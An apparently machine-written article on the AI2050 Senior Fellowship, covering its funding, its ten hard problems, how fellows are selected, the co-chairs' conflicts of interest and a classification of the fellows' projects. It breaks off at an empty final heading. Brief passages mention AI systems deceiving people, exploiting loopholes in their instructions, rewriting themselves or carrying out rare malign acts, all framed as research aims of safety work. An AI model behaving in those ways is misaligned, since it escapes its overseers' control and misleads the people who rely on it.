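# The AI2050 Senior Fellowship of Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences

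## The programme and its list of hard problems

The AI2050 Senior Fellowship is a research award that pays established scholars to work on problems its founders believe society must solve for artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well by 2050. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy Schmidt fund it, now through their nonprofit Schmidt Sciences. Thirty people have received the fellowship since 2022. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists five fellows for 2022, seven for 2023, five for 2024 and seven for 2025, and ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported six more for 2026.

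### Launch and funders

Schmidt Futures, then the couple's philanthropic initiative, launched AI2050 in February 2022, and the Schmidts committed $125 million over five years to the whole programme. Schmidt Futures did not say how much of that would go to senior researchers. Eric Schmidt conceived the programme with James Manyika, a former head of the McKinsey Global Institute who joined Google as a senior vice president in early 2022, and the two still co-chair it.

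Manyika framed the programme's "motivating question" as a thought experiment. The year is 2050, and "AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society. What happened?" Which problems did people solve, and which opportunities did they take, to get there? Someone who works backwards from a good outcome will list benefits to secure as well as dangers to avoid, and the resulting list includes both progress in medicine and the prevention of catastrophe. If the founders had started from the ways AI might go wrong, their list would probably have been shorter and more focused on safety.

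Schmidt Futures traced the idea to two publications, *The Age of AI*, a book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher, and an issue of the journal *Daedalus* on AI and society, which Manyika edited. *Getting AI Right*, his introduction to the issue (Manyika, 2022), discusses essays by four of the first five Senior Fellows: the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the roboticist Daniela Rus, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher John Tasioulas. The fifth was Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. Schmidt Futures also invited the issue's contributors to join an expert group for the programme, so AI2050 seems to have started among people whom at least one of its co-chairs already knew well.

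The award has since moved from Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Futures named the 2023 Senior cohort, which was the second. The Schmidts then set up Schmidt Sciences, which MIT News dates to 2024, as a separate charity under the computer scientist Stuart Feldman. In their launch statement, they said it had grown out of the core science work of Schmidt Futures over the previous five years. Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced that year's fellows on 10 December 2024. The motivating question and the co-chairs stayed the same.

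AI2050 also has a larger track, the Early Career Fellowship, for postdoctoral researchers and academics who do not yet have tenure. It began in November 2022 with the fifteen people named in Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Schmidt Sciences regards Senior Fellows as leaders who have already made significant contributions to their field. The philosopher David Danks, a 2026 Senior Fellow, receives $1 million over three years, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*, while the first Early Career Fellows could receive up to $300,000 over two. Early Career Fellows also get other support, such as introductions to people who might use their results. Candidates for both tracks enter through closed nomination and cannot apply themselves.

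Schmidt Sciences generally reserves five Senior and fifteen Early Career awards a year and adds more when it thinks the candidate pool is exceptional. Three of the five Senior cohorts have had more than five fellows, and every Early Career cohort after the first has had more than fifteen. The 22 Early Career Fellows of 2026 brought that track to 97 people, roughly three in four of all AI2050 fellows.

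### The ten problems

Schmidt Sciences says that every award must fund work on at least one of ten problems on a published list, which sets broad limits on what the programme can fund. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* groups the ten under four headings: Capabilities, Impact, Responsibility and Co-evolve.

The first three problems fall under Capabilities. Problem 1 is to overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI to build more powerful systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at any kind of problem. Manyika's examples include causal reasoning, the ability to form new scientific theories, and breakthroughs that reduce the computing and other resources AI needs. Problem 2 is to deal with the faults that make AI systems harmful or hard to trust, such as bias, false statements, leaks of private data, weak security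 and decisions that nobody can explain, especially where lives or livelihoods depend on the result. Problem 3 is to keep increasingly powerful systems under human control and align their goals with human goals. The examples include goals that a designer specified wrongly or that drift over time, systems that rewrite themselves, and catastrophic risks.

Safety and alignment thus share a heading with the attempt to build more powerful AI, because the goal in the full heading is AI that is more capable and more general and also "useful, safe and earns public trust". On this view safety is one of the qualities of a good system, and engineers should no more treat it as a separate subject than bridge-builders would. That view has some merit, but the grouping hides a tension, because success on problem 1 makes problem 3 more pressing. Manyika had kept these matters further apart in his *Daedalus*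 essay. He distinguished the "shortcomings" of existing systems, which correspond closely to problem 2, from the "hard problems" of what AI could not yet do, which correspond to problem 1. He took up alignment much later, under the question of how much about AI is really about humans, and stressed how hard it is to say which human preferences a machine should follow. The grouping also means that the number of fellows under Capabilities does not show how many work on safety, since projects to make AI stronger and projects to keep it under control both count there.

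The heading Impact covers what AI does for people and who benefits. Problem 4 is to use AI for "game-changing contributions" to large human problems, including disease and climate change, and to basic science, mathematics and space exploration. Problem 5 concerns the economy: the future of work, the ownership of creative content, competition between firms, and the position of countries and communities that do not lead in AI. Problem 6 is about taking part in AI's development, through wider access to the resources that AI research needs and the inclusion of a more diverse group of people and academic disciplines. It overlaps a good deal with Problem 5, which also covers those who are not at the front of the field but is mainly about living with AI's economic effects.

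Two problems of conduct fall under Responsibility. Problem 7 is to carry out research and release AI responsibly across many settings and cultures, including deciding when to publish a result and how to share a model openly. Problem 8 concerns rivalry and cooperation among countries and companies. Manyika mentions autonomous weapons, cyber-security, the governance of the most capable systems, verifiable treaties, and races in which developers sacrifice safety for speed. Much of what people call AI governance, and part of what they call AI safety, falls under problem 8 rather than problems 2 and 3.

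Under Co-evolve, the broadest heading, problem 9 is adapting governments, regulation, education and other institutions so that they can keep up with AI and use it. Problem 10 is "what it means to be human in the age of AI". Manyika explains it with a passage from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that once people no longer had to struggle for a living, their lasting problem would be how to use their freedom and live well. Manyika had quoted the same passage in *Daedalus*, where he added that most researchers did not believe the majority of humanity was close to facing that problem.

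Nine of the ten items begin with the word "Solved", which Manyika defines broadly. It covers solving a problem outright, making dramatic advances on it, or making enough progress to "stay significantly ahead of the challenges" as AI and its uses change. A society might meet the third standard in 2035 and fail it in 2040, without having lost any knowledge, because AI had advanced faster than the remedies. Manyika does not specify who would judge progress or by what measure. This loose definition suits a funder of long-term research well enough, but it makes it hard to say when work on any item is finished, and a single fellow's project can at best count as a contribution.

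### How the list came about and whether it has changed

Manyika compiled the list from earlier work involving him and Schmidt, and from conversations with AI researchers and people who study AI's effects on society. Schmidt Futures published the first version at the launch and promised to update it often. Manyika did not claim that the list was complete or final, and he expected to revise its categories. In August 2026 the official list was still dated June 2023, so it had gone more than three years without a change.

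*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research on all ten problems, preserves some of the earlier wording. The ten topics and their order match the present list, but some of the phrasing differs. Problem 1 as quoted in the survey refers to "powerful AI" and does not mention AGI, whereas the current version names AGI as one of the possibilities to realise. Problem 9 used to refer to institutions in general and now specifies "human governance institutions". These differences may not reflect real changes to the list, since Leech and colleagues may have shortened the items they quoted. Nothing suggests that the update of June 2023 altered the structure.

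Manyika has since condensed the ten problems to five in his own essay for the collection *The Digitalist Papers*, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) recounts on his blog. Four of the five correspond roughly to the four headings of the official list, and the fifth gives alignment with increasingly powerful AI its own heading. The essay also includes markers of progress, which the official list lacks. For alignment, these include robust technical methods for fitting AI systems to individual or collective preferences, ways of coping with deception by capable systems, and protocols agreed in advance for the emergence of superintelligent capabilities. For the economy, one marker is that AI that assists workers should have a bigger effect than AI that displaces them. These markers are still loose, but they are specific enough for people to debate whether they have been met. Schmidt Sciences has added neither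 the new heading nor the markers to the list that governs its awards.

### Whether anyone could solve such problems

The survey by Leech and colleagues is the fullest treatment of the list, but it is best read as a historical record. They searched for significant work from 2017 to 2022 and closed their literature review in January 2023. They warned that many of their statements about the limits of AI might become false within a year or two, and some have, such as the statement that most systems could not work over long time horizons. The survey is also not an outside assessment, because a Schmidt fund helped pay for it and Schmidt and Manyika supplied the list.

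Its discussion of whether the problems can be solved at all has held up better. Garfinkel, who wrote that part, starts from the idea of a "wicked problem", Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's term for inherently unsolvable social problems. Such problems mix facts with values, have no conclusive test of success, and allow no learning by trial and error. People explain them in incompatible ways, and each is connected to others. On this account, city plumbing is a tame problem because engineers know how to design a near-optimal system. A city's mass-transit network is much less tame, since every choice has good and bad effects that somebody has to weigh.

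Garfinkel argues that the ten problems are not wicked if researchers state them realistically and precisely enough. His argument depends on separating facts from values. A problem that is largely about facts should have a near-optimal solution if people agree on how to score the outcomes. Problems 1 and 4 seem to be of this kind, because experts have accepted ways to check whether a new method overcomes an old limitation. Problems 3 and 6 to 9, however, directly involve human values, and people judge a proposed solution by how well it fits the values they hold. Garfinkel gives the example of a technology that helps an informed electorate keep democratic control. People who prefer democracy would consider it progress on problem 9, but a ruling elite that wanted AI surveillance to protect it from accountability would look for different breakthroughs. On problem 10, he grants that the inquiry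 into being human has no end point, and relies on the working understanding that the history of philosophy provides.

Garfinkel concedes more than his conclusion reflects. By his account, five of the ten problems are good candidates for wickedness and a sixth has no stopping point. He does not discuss problems 2 and 5 individually. Only problems 1 and 4 are clearly not wicked, and Leech and colleagues, who call these two "the accelerator pedal", found that they were already the most heavily researched and best funded. Making a problem precise can also change what it is about. For example, researchers can test whether a training method stops a system from exploiting loopholes in its instructions, which is a precise version of one part of problem 3. A good result would still leave open whose goals the system ought to serve.

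Manyika's loose sense of "solve" somewhat weakens the objection. If it is enough to stay ahead of a problem, the lack of a stopping point is no great obstacle, because the work was never meant to end. His definition does not help with the disagreement over values, however, because people who want different things from AI will also disagree about whether they are ahead.

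## Award size, duration and selection

A Senior Fellowship seems to be worth about $1 million. The UVA School of Data Science reported that sum for David Danks, and Schmidt Futures' *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* gives up to $7 million for the seven fellows of 2023, which implies the same average. For later cohorts, Schmidt Sciences gave one total for both tracks. It offered up to $12 million to 25 fellows in 2024 and more than $18 million to 28 in 2025. The total for 2026 is up to $16 million (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*).

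| Cohort | Senior Fellows | Announced sum | What the sum covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | None for the senior awards | – | Probably two years |
| 2023 | 7 | Up to $7 million | The seven Senior Fellows only | Probably two years |
| 2024 | 5 | Up to $12 million | All 25 fellows, both tracks | Two years |
| 2025 | 7 | More than $18 million | All 28 fellows, both tracks | Three years |
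| 2026 | 6 | Up to $16 million | All 28 fellows, both tracks | Three years |

The $12 million figure applies only to 2024, although *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) links to the 2024 announcement when introducing the 2026 cohort.

All these figures are promised amounts, and most are maximums. For 2025, the funder described the 28 scholars as "eligible to receive" the money. Some universities omitted this qualification. Harvard SEAS's *Schmidt Sciences awards early career fellowships* (2025), for example, described the $18 million as already awarded. Private foundations in the United States must list their grants, with recipients and amounts, on their yearly tax return, form 990-PF, so the returns of the Schmidts' foundations are the natural place to check what was actually paid.

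### From two years to three

The awards became longer between December 2024 and November 2025. Schmidt Sciences described two years of funding for both tracks when it announced the 2024 cohort. Harvard SEAS and the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship* both report three years for the 2025 cohort. Schmidt Sciences also promised Senior Fellows a "2-year award" on an undated earlier version of the fellows page, which fits this timing and is the main reason to think that the 2022 and 2023 cohorts also had two years.

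If the senior award stayed at $1 million, lengthening it from two years to three cut its yearly value from $500,000 to about $333,000. This is an inference, because the only individual sum in the announcements is for a three-year award, but the 2026 total supports it. The old early-career awards paid up to $300,000 over two years, which at the same yearly rate comes to $450,000 over three. Six senior awards of $1 million and 22 early-career awards of $450,000 would cost $15.9 million, close to the announced $16 million. This suggests that Schmidt Sciences lengthened both awards but increased only the early-career one, in proportion to its length.

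At those rates, the 2025 cohort's seven senior and 21 early-career awards would total $16.45 million, well short of the "more than $18 million" that Schmidt Sciences announced. Either some awards were larger that year or the announced total included something besides the basic awards.

A cruder calculation, which avoids guessing how the two tracks divide the money, spreads the announced sums evenly over all fellows and years. It gives $240,000 per fellow per year for 2024, about $214,000 for 2025 and about $190,000 for 2026. Senior Fellows made up a fifth of the cohort in 2024 and slightly more in 2026, so a change in the mix does not explain the fall. A third year lets fellows keep a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher for longer, but they can afford fewer such people at once.

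Fellows can get money on top of the award. The 2025 fellows could apply for grants to work with one another, according to Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship*, and Kohlhaas mentions further funding for collaborations and computing in 2026. A fellow whose project needs a lot of computing could therefore receive noticeably more than $1 million, though neither source gives an amount for the extra funding.

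The award is not especially large by the funder's own standards. Schmidt Sciences committed up to $20 million to eight researchers in another of its programmes, the Polymaths of 2026, an average of up to $2.5 million each, according to a headline in its *News and Updates*.

### The share of the $125 million

Thirty senior awards of $1 million would cost $30 million, or 24% of the $125 million that the Schmidts committed to AI2050. This is also an inference, because it assumes that the figures for 2023 and for Danks apply to all the other senior fellows.

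The early-career track probably accounts for more of the commitment. Its first 15 fellows could receive up to $4 million in total, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Three SCS Researchers Named as AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, and Schmidt Sciences allocated up to $5.5 million to the 2023 group. Adding these to the sums in the table gives $62.5 million for both tracks over five cohorts, excluding the first five Senior Fellows. If those five received $1 million each, the total is $67.5 million, or 54% of the commitment. Collaboration grants, computing, events and staff must account for some of the remainder, but probably not all of it. The Schmidts may not have spent the rest.

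The original five-year commitment ends in February 2027. Schmidt Sciences named the latest cohort on 1 October 2026, and no headline in *News and Updates* up to that date announces a renewal. A three-year award made in late 2026 lasts until 2029, but that does not commit the funder to new cohorts.

### How a researcher becomes a fellow

Selection starts with a nomination. The fullest public account of the later stages is *Associate, AI2050*, a Schmidt Sciences job advertisement for a post managing the fellowship. The associate runs selection and review, working with the director of the funder's AI institute to assess candidates and their proposals internally, carry out "diligence" (which normally means checking a candidate and a plan before committing money), and coordinate a review by experts. Once an award is approved, the associate and a grants manager arrange the payment. During the award,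 the associate keeps in touch with the fellow's team and helps decide whether it needs more support.

The advertisement does not specify the order of the tasks or who approves an award. It mentions a review committee, but that committee evaluates "new opportunities for future program direction", so it may have no part in choosing fellows. The reference to proposals means that nominees, or the people who nominate them, have to present a plan of work, and that the fellowship is not simply a prize for past achievement.

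In 2024 Schmidt Sciences said that it selected Senior Fellows "based on existing contributions to the field". It also wants the project to be bold, ambitious and useful to society, often across several disciplines, and of a kind that is "typically hard to fund".

These criteria are in tension because established leaders are the researchers best able to raise money elsewhere. An award therefore adds most when a leading figure wants to do something that the usual funders would turn down. That may well be true of a philosopher studying how AI changes human values, but it is less certain for a prominent computer scientist who already directs a large laboratory. Schmidt Sciences has not explained how it weighs a candidate's record against the project, or how it establishes that a project is hard to fund.

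Schmidt Futures named the first five fellows on the day it launched the programme, and in the same statement promised to explain its approach to nominations "in the coming months". A CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego also listed Rediet Abebe, who was studying how AI can help to measure and reduce inequality, among the first fellows. Abebe told CNBC that she had declined the award and had asked the programme to remove her name from consideration. The report does not give her reason, so her refusal is not evidence of a particular objection to the funder or its methods.

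Schmidt Sciences does not identify the nominators or explain how it finds them on its public pages about the fellowship. It does not say how many people they nominate or how many of those it rejects, so outsiders cannot work out the success rate. Outsiders also cannot compare the fellows with the candidates who narrowly missed selection, which would be the most useful comparison for measuring what the awards achieve. The expert reviewers are anonymous too, and Schmidt Sciences publishes no rules for cases in which a nominator, reviewer or co-chair has ties to a candidate, though it may have such rules internally.

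### For and against closed nomination

The practical argument for nomination is that there are only about five senior awards a year. If anyone could apply, almost all applicants would spend time on a proposal and be rejected. Schmidt Sciences' team page for AI2050 lists four people besides the Schmidts and Manyika, one of them an adviser. A team that size can handle a short list of nominees each year, but it would need far more staff to handle thousands of applications.

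Nomination may also bring in people who would never have applied for AI funding. The 2023 cohort included Stephanie Dinkins, an artist, and Kelly Chibale, who works on drug discovery at the University of Cape Town. Nobody can tell whether either would have entered an open competition, but most applicants to one would probably have been computer scientists. Nomination can also help unusual projects, because a nominator who knows the candidate's work can vouch for an idea that looks odd on paper, while an applicant who has to satisfy a panel of strangers has reason to propose something conventional.

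That familiarity is also the method's main weakness, because people nominate those they know or know of, and they tend to know colleagues at places like their own. The list of fellows is consistent with this. Based on the affiliations Schmidt Sciences now gives, 16 of the 24 Senior Fellows named up to 2025 work at five universities: five at Stanford, three each at MIT, Oxford and Toronto, and two at Berkeley. Chibale is the only Senior Fellow at a university outside North America and Britain. Schmidt Futures said at the launch that AI2050 would include people in Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America. The early-career track has gone further towards that aim, with fellows in India and Singapore.

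Growth has not added many institutions or countries either. After the 2024 awards, Schmidt Sciences counted 71 fellows at 37 institutions in seven countries. A year later, according to Harvard SEAS, there were 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries, a net gain of 28 fellows but only five institutions and one country. These counts are slightly unreliable because fellows sometimes change jobs, but most of the new fellowships evidently went to institutions that already had a fellow.

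Nomination may not have caused this concentration. The five universities employ many leading AI researchers, so an open competition that judged people on their existing contributions might have produced a similar list. The selection criterion could matter as much as the nomination process. Separating their effects would require knowing who was nominated and who was rejected.

The objection to secrecy is stronger, because nomination does not require it. Nominators have good reason to remain anonymous, since they will write more frankly if candidates cannot find out what they said. That reason does not apply to the number of nominees, their countries, the rules on conflicts of interest, or the names of reviewers published a year or two later. Schmidt Sciences could release all of these and still keep applications closed. Because it spends private money, it owes the public less explanation than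 a government research council does. But the programme's stated purpose is to make AI turn out well for society as a whole, so outsiders have a fair reason to ask how it chooses fellows.

### The co-chairs' outside interests

Both co-chairs have interests in the subject they fund. When Manyika joined Google, he had been an unpaid senior adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. In late 2025, Hintsa (2025) still identified him as both co-chair of AI2050 and a senior vice president at Google. The funder disclosed both titles in its 2024 announcement.

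Manyika's post at Google is public, but it still creates a potential conflict of interest. Google builds and sells AI, so it stands to gain from research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to run. It also has a stake in research on competition between firms, when to release a model, and how governments should regulate the industry. The hard problems list covers all of these topics. A fellow whose results were awkward for Google would report them to a programme that a Google executive helps to lead. There is no evidence that Manyika has favoured or blocked anyone for these reasons.

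Schmidt's documented interests are partly political. He chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence from 2018 to 2021. According to NBC San Diego, the commission warned that China could soon overtake the United States as the leading power in AI. In October 2021, the Schmidts founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that recommends ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness. A fellow working on international rivalry, under problem 8, might think that talk of a race with China is itself dangerous, and wonder how welcome that view would be. The research and policies that AI2050 supports could also raise or lower the value of any stake that either man holds in an AI company, and the programme's announcements do not list such holdings.

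Some fellows also have companies. In its 2024 announcement, Schmidt Sciences described Fei-Fei Li as a co-founder of World Labs and Daniela Rus as the founder of Liquid AI, and treated both companies as marks of distinction. Rus's award was for work on liquid neural networks, which are compact and can keep learning after their initial training. Schmidt Sciences mentions her pioneering use of them in the same sentence as Liquid AI. A company can be the quickest way to get an invention into use, but it also means that a charitable award can raise the value of a private firm. This is common in university engineering, and universities normally manage it with written rules.

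The criticism CNBC reported at the launch was more about priorities than conflicts of interest. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wanted the money to go to researchers who were making AI more sustainable, and thought many large technology companies were too focused on huge models that were expensive to train. He also asked for more work on making AI systems interpretable, so that people can see why a system reaches a decision. CNBC's report includes no reply from Schmidt Futures. The programme was already funding some work on interpretability, which was one of the aims of Stuart Russell's project, and problem 1 on the list is broad enough to include work on sustainability.

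Under AI2050's rules, according to Schmidt Sciences, the work it supports is open-source and published. This offers some protection against private capture, because Google, or any company in which a co-chair has an interest, should get the results no earlier than its competitors do. The rule does not affect which projects are funded, and Schmidt Sciences has not made public who has the final say on that. If Schmidt and Manyika leave the choice of fellows to staff and outside experts, their interests affect the awards mainly through the list of problems, which anyone can read and criticise. If the co-chairs make the final choice themselves, their interests would affect every award.

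## What the thirty projects are about

The Senior Fellows' projects range from finding drugs for African patients to estimating how likely an AI system is to carry out a malign plan. Schmidt Sciences has a web page for each fellow that outlines the project and the hard problem it belongs to.

ELLIS names two of the six Senior Fellows of 2026, Francis Bach and Bernhard Schölkopf. The UVA School of Data Science names David Danks, and Moore and Halpern name Sendhil Mullainathan. The other two share the last row of the table. The table describes 21 projects and leaves nine blank, because a project can't be reliably inferred from the fellow's field. Mullainathan, for example, is an economist, but his project is about turning patterns that AI can detect into testable theories.

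"Probably" marks a group inferred from the wording of Manyika's list. If the label on a fellow's page differs from the group's name, it appears in brackets. The entries for Anima Anandkumar and Stephanie Dinkins describe their work in general.

| Fellow | Cohort | Institution | Official group | Project | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson | 2022 | Stanford | Probably Impact | Measuring an AI-powered economy | Economics |
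| Percy Liang | 2022 | Stanford | Capabilities (Assurance) | Measuring and redesigning foundation models | General AI methods |
| Daniela Rus | 2022 | MIT | Capabilities | Liquid neural networks | General AI methods |
| Stuart Russell | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Capabilities | Provably safe general-purpose AI | Safety and alignment |
| John Tasioulas | 2022 | Oxford | Co-evolve (Meaning) | New human rights for the age of AI | Governance and ethics |
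| Anima Anandkumar | 2023 | Caltech | Impact (Great Opportunities) | AI for scientific simulation and design | Science and health |
| Kelly Chibale | 2023 | Cape Town | Impact (Great Opportunities) | Open-source models for drug discovery in Africa | Science and health |
| Stephanie Dinkins | 2023 | Stony Brook | Responsibility | Art that argues for inclusive AI | Arts and humanities |
| Gillian Hadfield | 2023 | Johns Hopkins | Capabilities (Alignment) | AI that understands human norms | Safety and alignment |
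| Fei-Fei Li | 2023 | Stanford | – | – | – |
| Tobias Rees | 2023 | Limn | – | – | – |
| Josh Tenenbaum | 2023 | MIT | – | – | – |
| David Autor | 2024 | MIT | Impact (Economics) | How AI tools interact with human expertise | Economics |
| Yejin Choi | 2024 | Stanford | Capabilities (problem 3 in full) | Aligning AI with diverse human values | Safety and alignment |
| Carla Gomes | 2024 | Cornell | Impact (Great Opportunities) | AI for biodiversity and hydropower planning | Science and health |
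| Roger Grosse | 2024 | Toronto | Capabilities (Alignment) | Algorithms for showing that AI is safe | Safety and alignment |
| Michael Wooldridge | 2024 | Oxford | Capabilities | Multi-agent systems with language models | General AI methods |
| Alán Aspuru-Guzik | 2025 | Toronto | Probably Impact | An "AI chemist" to work with human chemists | Science and health |
| Surya Ganguli | 2025 | Stanford | – | – | – |
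| Shirley Ho | 2025 | Flatiron Institute and NYU | Capabilities or Impact | Joining specialised scientific models to general ones | Science and health |
| Sheila McIlraith | 2025 | Toronto | Probably Capabilities | AI that takes account of others' welfare | Safety and alignment |
| Dawn Song | 2025 | UC Berkeley | – | – | – |
| Philip Torr | 2025 | Oxford | – | – | – |
| Luke Zettlemoyer | 2025 | Washington | – | – | – |
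| Francis Bach | 2026 | Inria | Probably Capabilities | Auditing whether AI actions are justified | Safety and alignment |
| David Danks | 2026 | Virginia | Probably Co-evolve | How AI and human values change each other | Governance and ethics |
| Sendhil Mullainathan | 2026 | MIT | Capabilities or Impact | From AI-detected patterns to testable theories | Science and health |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | 2026 | ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Max Planck Institute | Probably Capabilities | Causal world models | General AI methods |
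| Two others | 2026 | – | – | – | – |

### The official groups

Each label normally stands for a single problem. Schmidt Sciences' *David Autor* lists the hard problem as "Economics", where an older version of the page gave the full text of problem 5. By the same logic, "Assurance" seems to mean problem 2, "Alignment" problem 3, "Great Opportunities" problem 4 and "Meaning" problem 10. "Capabilities" could also refer to the group of that name, but it most likely means problem 1.

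The thirteen official labels in the table, all from the first three cohorts, divide as follows.

| Official group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 (75%) | 1 (25%) | 3 (60%) | 7 (54%) |
| Impact | 0 | 2 (50%) | 2 (40%) | 4 (31%) |
| Responsibility | 0 | 1 (25%) | 0 | 1 (8%) |
| Co-evolve | 1 (25%) | 0 | 0 | 1 (8%) |

Adding the inferred groups does not change the distribution much. Capabilities then has ten of 21 fellows (48%), or twelve (57%) if Ho and Mullainathan belong there. The inferred groups add one fellow to Impact for 2022, one each to Capabilities and Impact for 2025, and two to Capabilities and one to Co-evolve for 2026.

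Three of the ten problems have no fellow among the thirteen: problem 6, on who takes part in AI's development, problem 8, on rivalry between countries and companies, and problem 9, on adapting institutions. This is true only if Dinkins's label means problem 7, as Schmidt Sciences' *Stephanie Dinkins* suggests by describing her public advocacy of inclusive AI. Some projects help address these three problems anyway. Chibale's would give African scientists their own AI tools, which is close to the purpose of problem 6.

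### A count by main aim

A more informative method is to sort each project by the result it would deliver if it succeeded, whatever the fellow's discipline or methods. Safety and alignment covers projects that would make AI less harmful, keep it under control or fit it better to human values. Governance and ethics covers those that would give society new rules, rights or guidance. Science and health covers those that would produce knowledge or treatments outside AI research, and general AI methods covers those that would produce better or better-understood AI with no particular use in view. Economics covers work on AI's economic effects, and arts and humanities covers artistic or interpretive work.

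| Main aim | 2022 (5 of 5) | 2023 (4 of 7) | 2024 (5 of 5) | 2025 (3 of 7) | 2026 (4 of 6) | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 1 (20%) | 1 (25%) | 2 (40%) | 1 (33%) | 1 (25%) | 6 (29%) |
| Governance and ethics | 1 (20%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (25%) | 2 (10%) |
| Economics | 1 (20%) | 0 | 1 (20%) | 0 | 0 | 2 (10%) |
| Science and health | 0 | 2 (50%) | 1 (20%) | 2 (67%) | 1 (25%) | 6 (29%) |
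| General AI methods | 2 (40%) | 0 | 1 (20%) | 0 | 1 (25%) | 4 (19%) |
| Arts and humanities | 0 | 1 (25%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (5%) |

The six safety projects address quite different harms. Grosse's responds most directly to severe risk. Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* says it expects that AGI systems will learn "potentially catastrophic capabilities" and that developers will have to demonstrate that these systems are safe. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would need algorithms that do not yet exist. Grosse wants to develop two of them. One would determine which properties of a model a stage of training has changed. The other would find rare behaviours, or put an upper limit on their probability, so that a developer could assess the risk of a malign act too rare to appear in ordinary testing.

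Choi's project is about whose values a system follows. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Yejin Choi*, she plans a theory of pluralism, ways to measure and train for it, a catalogue of human values called ValueGenome, and a process of reflection that people can interpret. Hadfield starts from the way humans classify behaviour as acceptable or not and get each other to choose what is acceptable. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield*, she wants AI to be able to take part in making and adapting such rules, and wants to ensure that developers build it that way. The University of Toronto's *Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Sheila McIlraith named AI2050 Senior Fellows* explains that McIlraith wants AI to have a "theory of mind", an understanding of what others believe, want and intend, and an incentive to act with their welfare in mind. The incentive is essential because a system that understood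 people well but had no regard for them would be better at manipulating them.

The science projects are just as varied. Schmidt Sciences' *Carla Gomes* describes planning hydropower expansion to meet energy demand with the least damage to people and nature. Ho, according to the Simons Foundation's *CCA Senior Research Scientist Shirley Ho Named an AI2050 Senior Fellow*, wants to combine specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with general models that can reason about science but don't understand it deeply. Chibale argues that researchers need to develop drugs where the patients live, partly for biological reasons. Africa's population is genetically diverse, and Schmidt Sciences' *Kelly Chibale* stresses that genes, living conditions and effective treatment interact.

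Brynjolfsson, one of the two economists, asks in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* how to measure an economy that uses AI, since governments and companies base decisions on these measurements. Autor, the other economist, objects that policymakers urge engineers to build "labor-augmenting" technology when the term has no formal meaning in the usual models of automation, so nobody can act on the advice. He proposes to define it through the economics of expertise.

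### Why the counts differ

The official groups follow Manyika's list, which places safety under Capabilities. Four of the seven fellows in that group (Russell, Hadfield, Choi and Grosse) have safety as their main aim, and the other three (Liang, Rus and Wooldridge) work on general methods. More than half of the work counted under "Capabilities: 54%" is therefore aimed mainly at safety rather than at making AI stronger.

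The individual labels don't reliably show which projects are about safety. Russell's label is "Capabilities", although Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* gives provably safe AI as the goal. The funder may have chosen the label because he proposes a different technical foundation for general-purpose AI. Liang's label is "Assurance", but according to Schmidt Sciences' *Percy Liang*, he studies foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) as a whole, including how their capabilities arise and how to make them efficient. Counting the labels for problems 2 and 3 also gives four safety projects among the thirteen, but the count includes Liang instead of Russell, so the total is right only because the two discrepancies cancel out.

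This sorting depends on judgement, and several fellows could reasonably go in other groups. Hadfield's interest in legal systems would fit under governance, and McIlraith's work on theory of mind could count as a general method. In an announcement quoted by the Simons Foundation, Schmidt Sciences presented Ho's work as a step towards "scientific artificial general intelligence", which would be both a scientific tool and a more capable AI. Mullainathan's project also fits both descriptions, and Schölkopf hopes to support scientific discovery too. Dinkins could go under ethics, and Danks describes his research as being about human-AI alignment.

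These choices affect the safety category most. Adding Liang and Danks would raise it to eight of 21 projects, or 38%. Limiting it to attempts to guarantee or check that a system behaves safely would leave only the projects of Russell, Grosse and Bach, or 14%. The nine projects outside the count create even more uncertainty. Across all thirty fellows, the share under the original rule is between 20% and 50%.

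### Whether the mix has changed

There is no clear trend in safety work. Each cohort has one safety project in the count except 2024, which has two. Two of the nine classified projects from 2022 and 2023 are about safety, compared with four of the twelve since. If the six safety projects were spread at random among the 21, the first two cohorts would have two or fewer about 48% of the time.

Cohorts this small could hide a real change or suggest a false one. If each award had a two-in-seven chance of going to safety, the overall share in the count, a cohort of five would have no safety fellow about 19% of the time and three or more about 14% of the time.

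Science and health projects rose from none of five in 2022 to six of the sixteen since. That looks more like a shift, but the first cohort would have no such project about 15% of the time by chance alone, and at least one pattern like this is likely to turn up among six categories. The 2025 figures are especially weak because they cover only three of the seven fellows. The American Bazaar reported that the 2025 fellows would build AI scientists, design safer models and improve AI for biology and medicine, but its summary covers both tracks, so it is weak evidence about the senior awards.

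### Disciplines and countries

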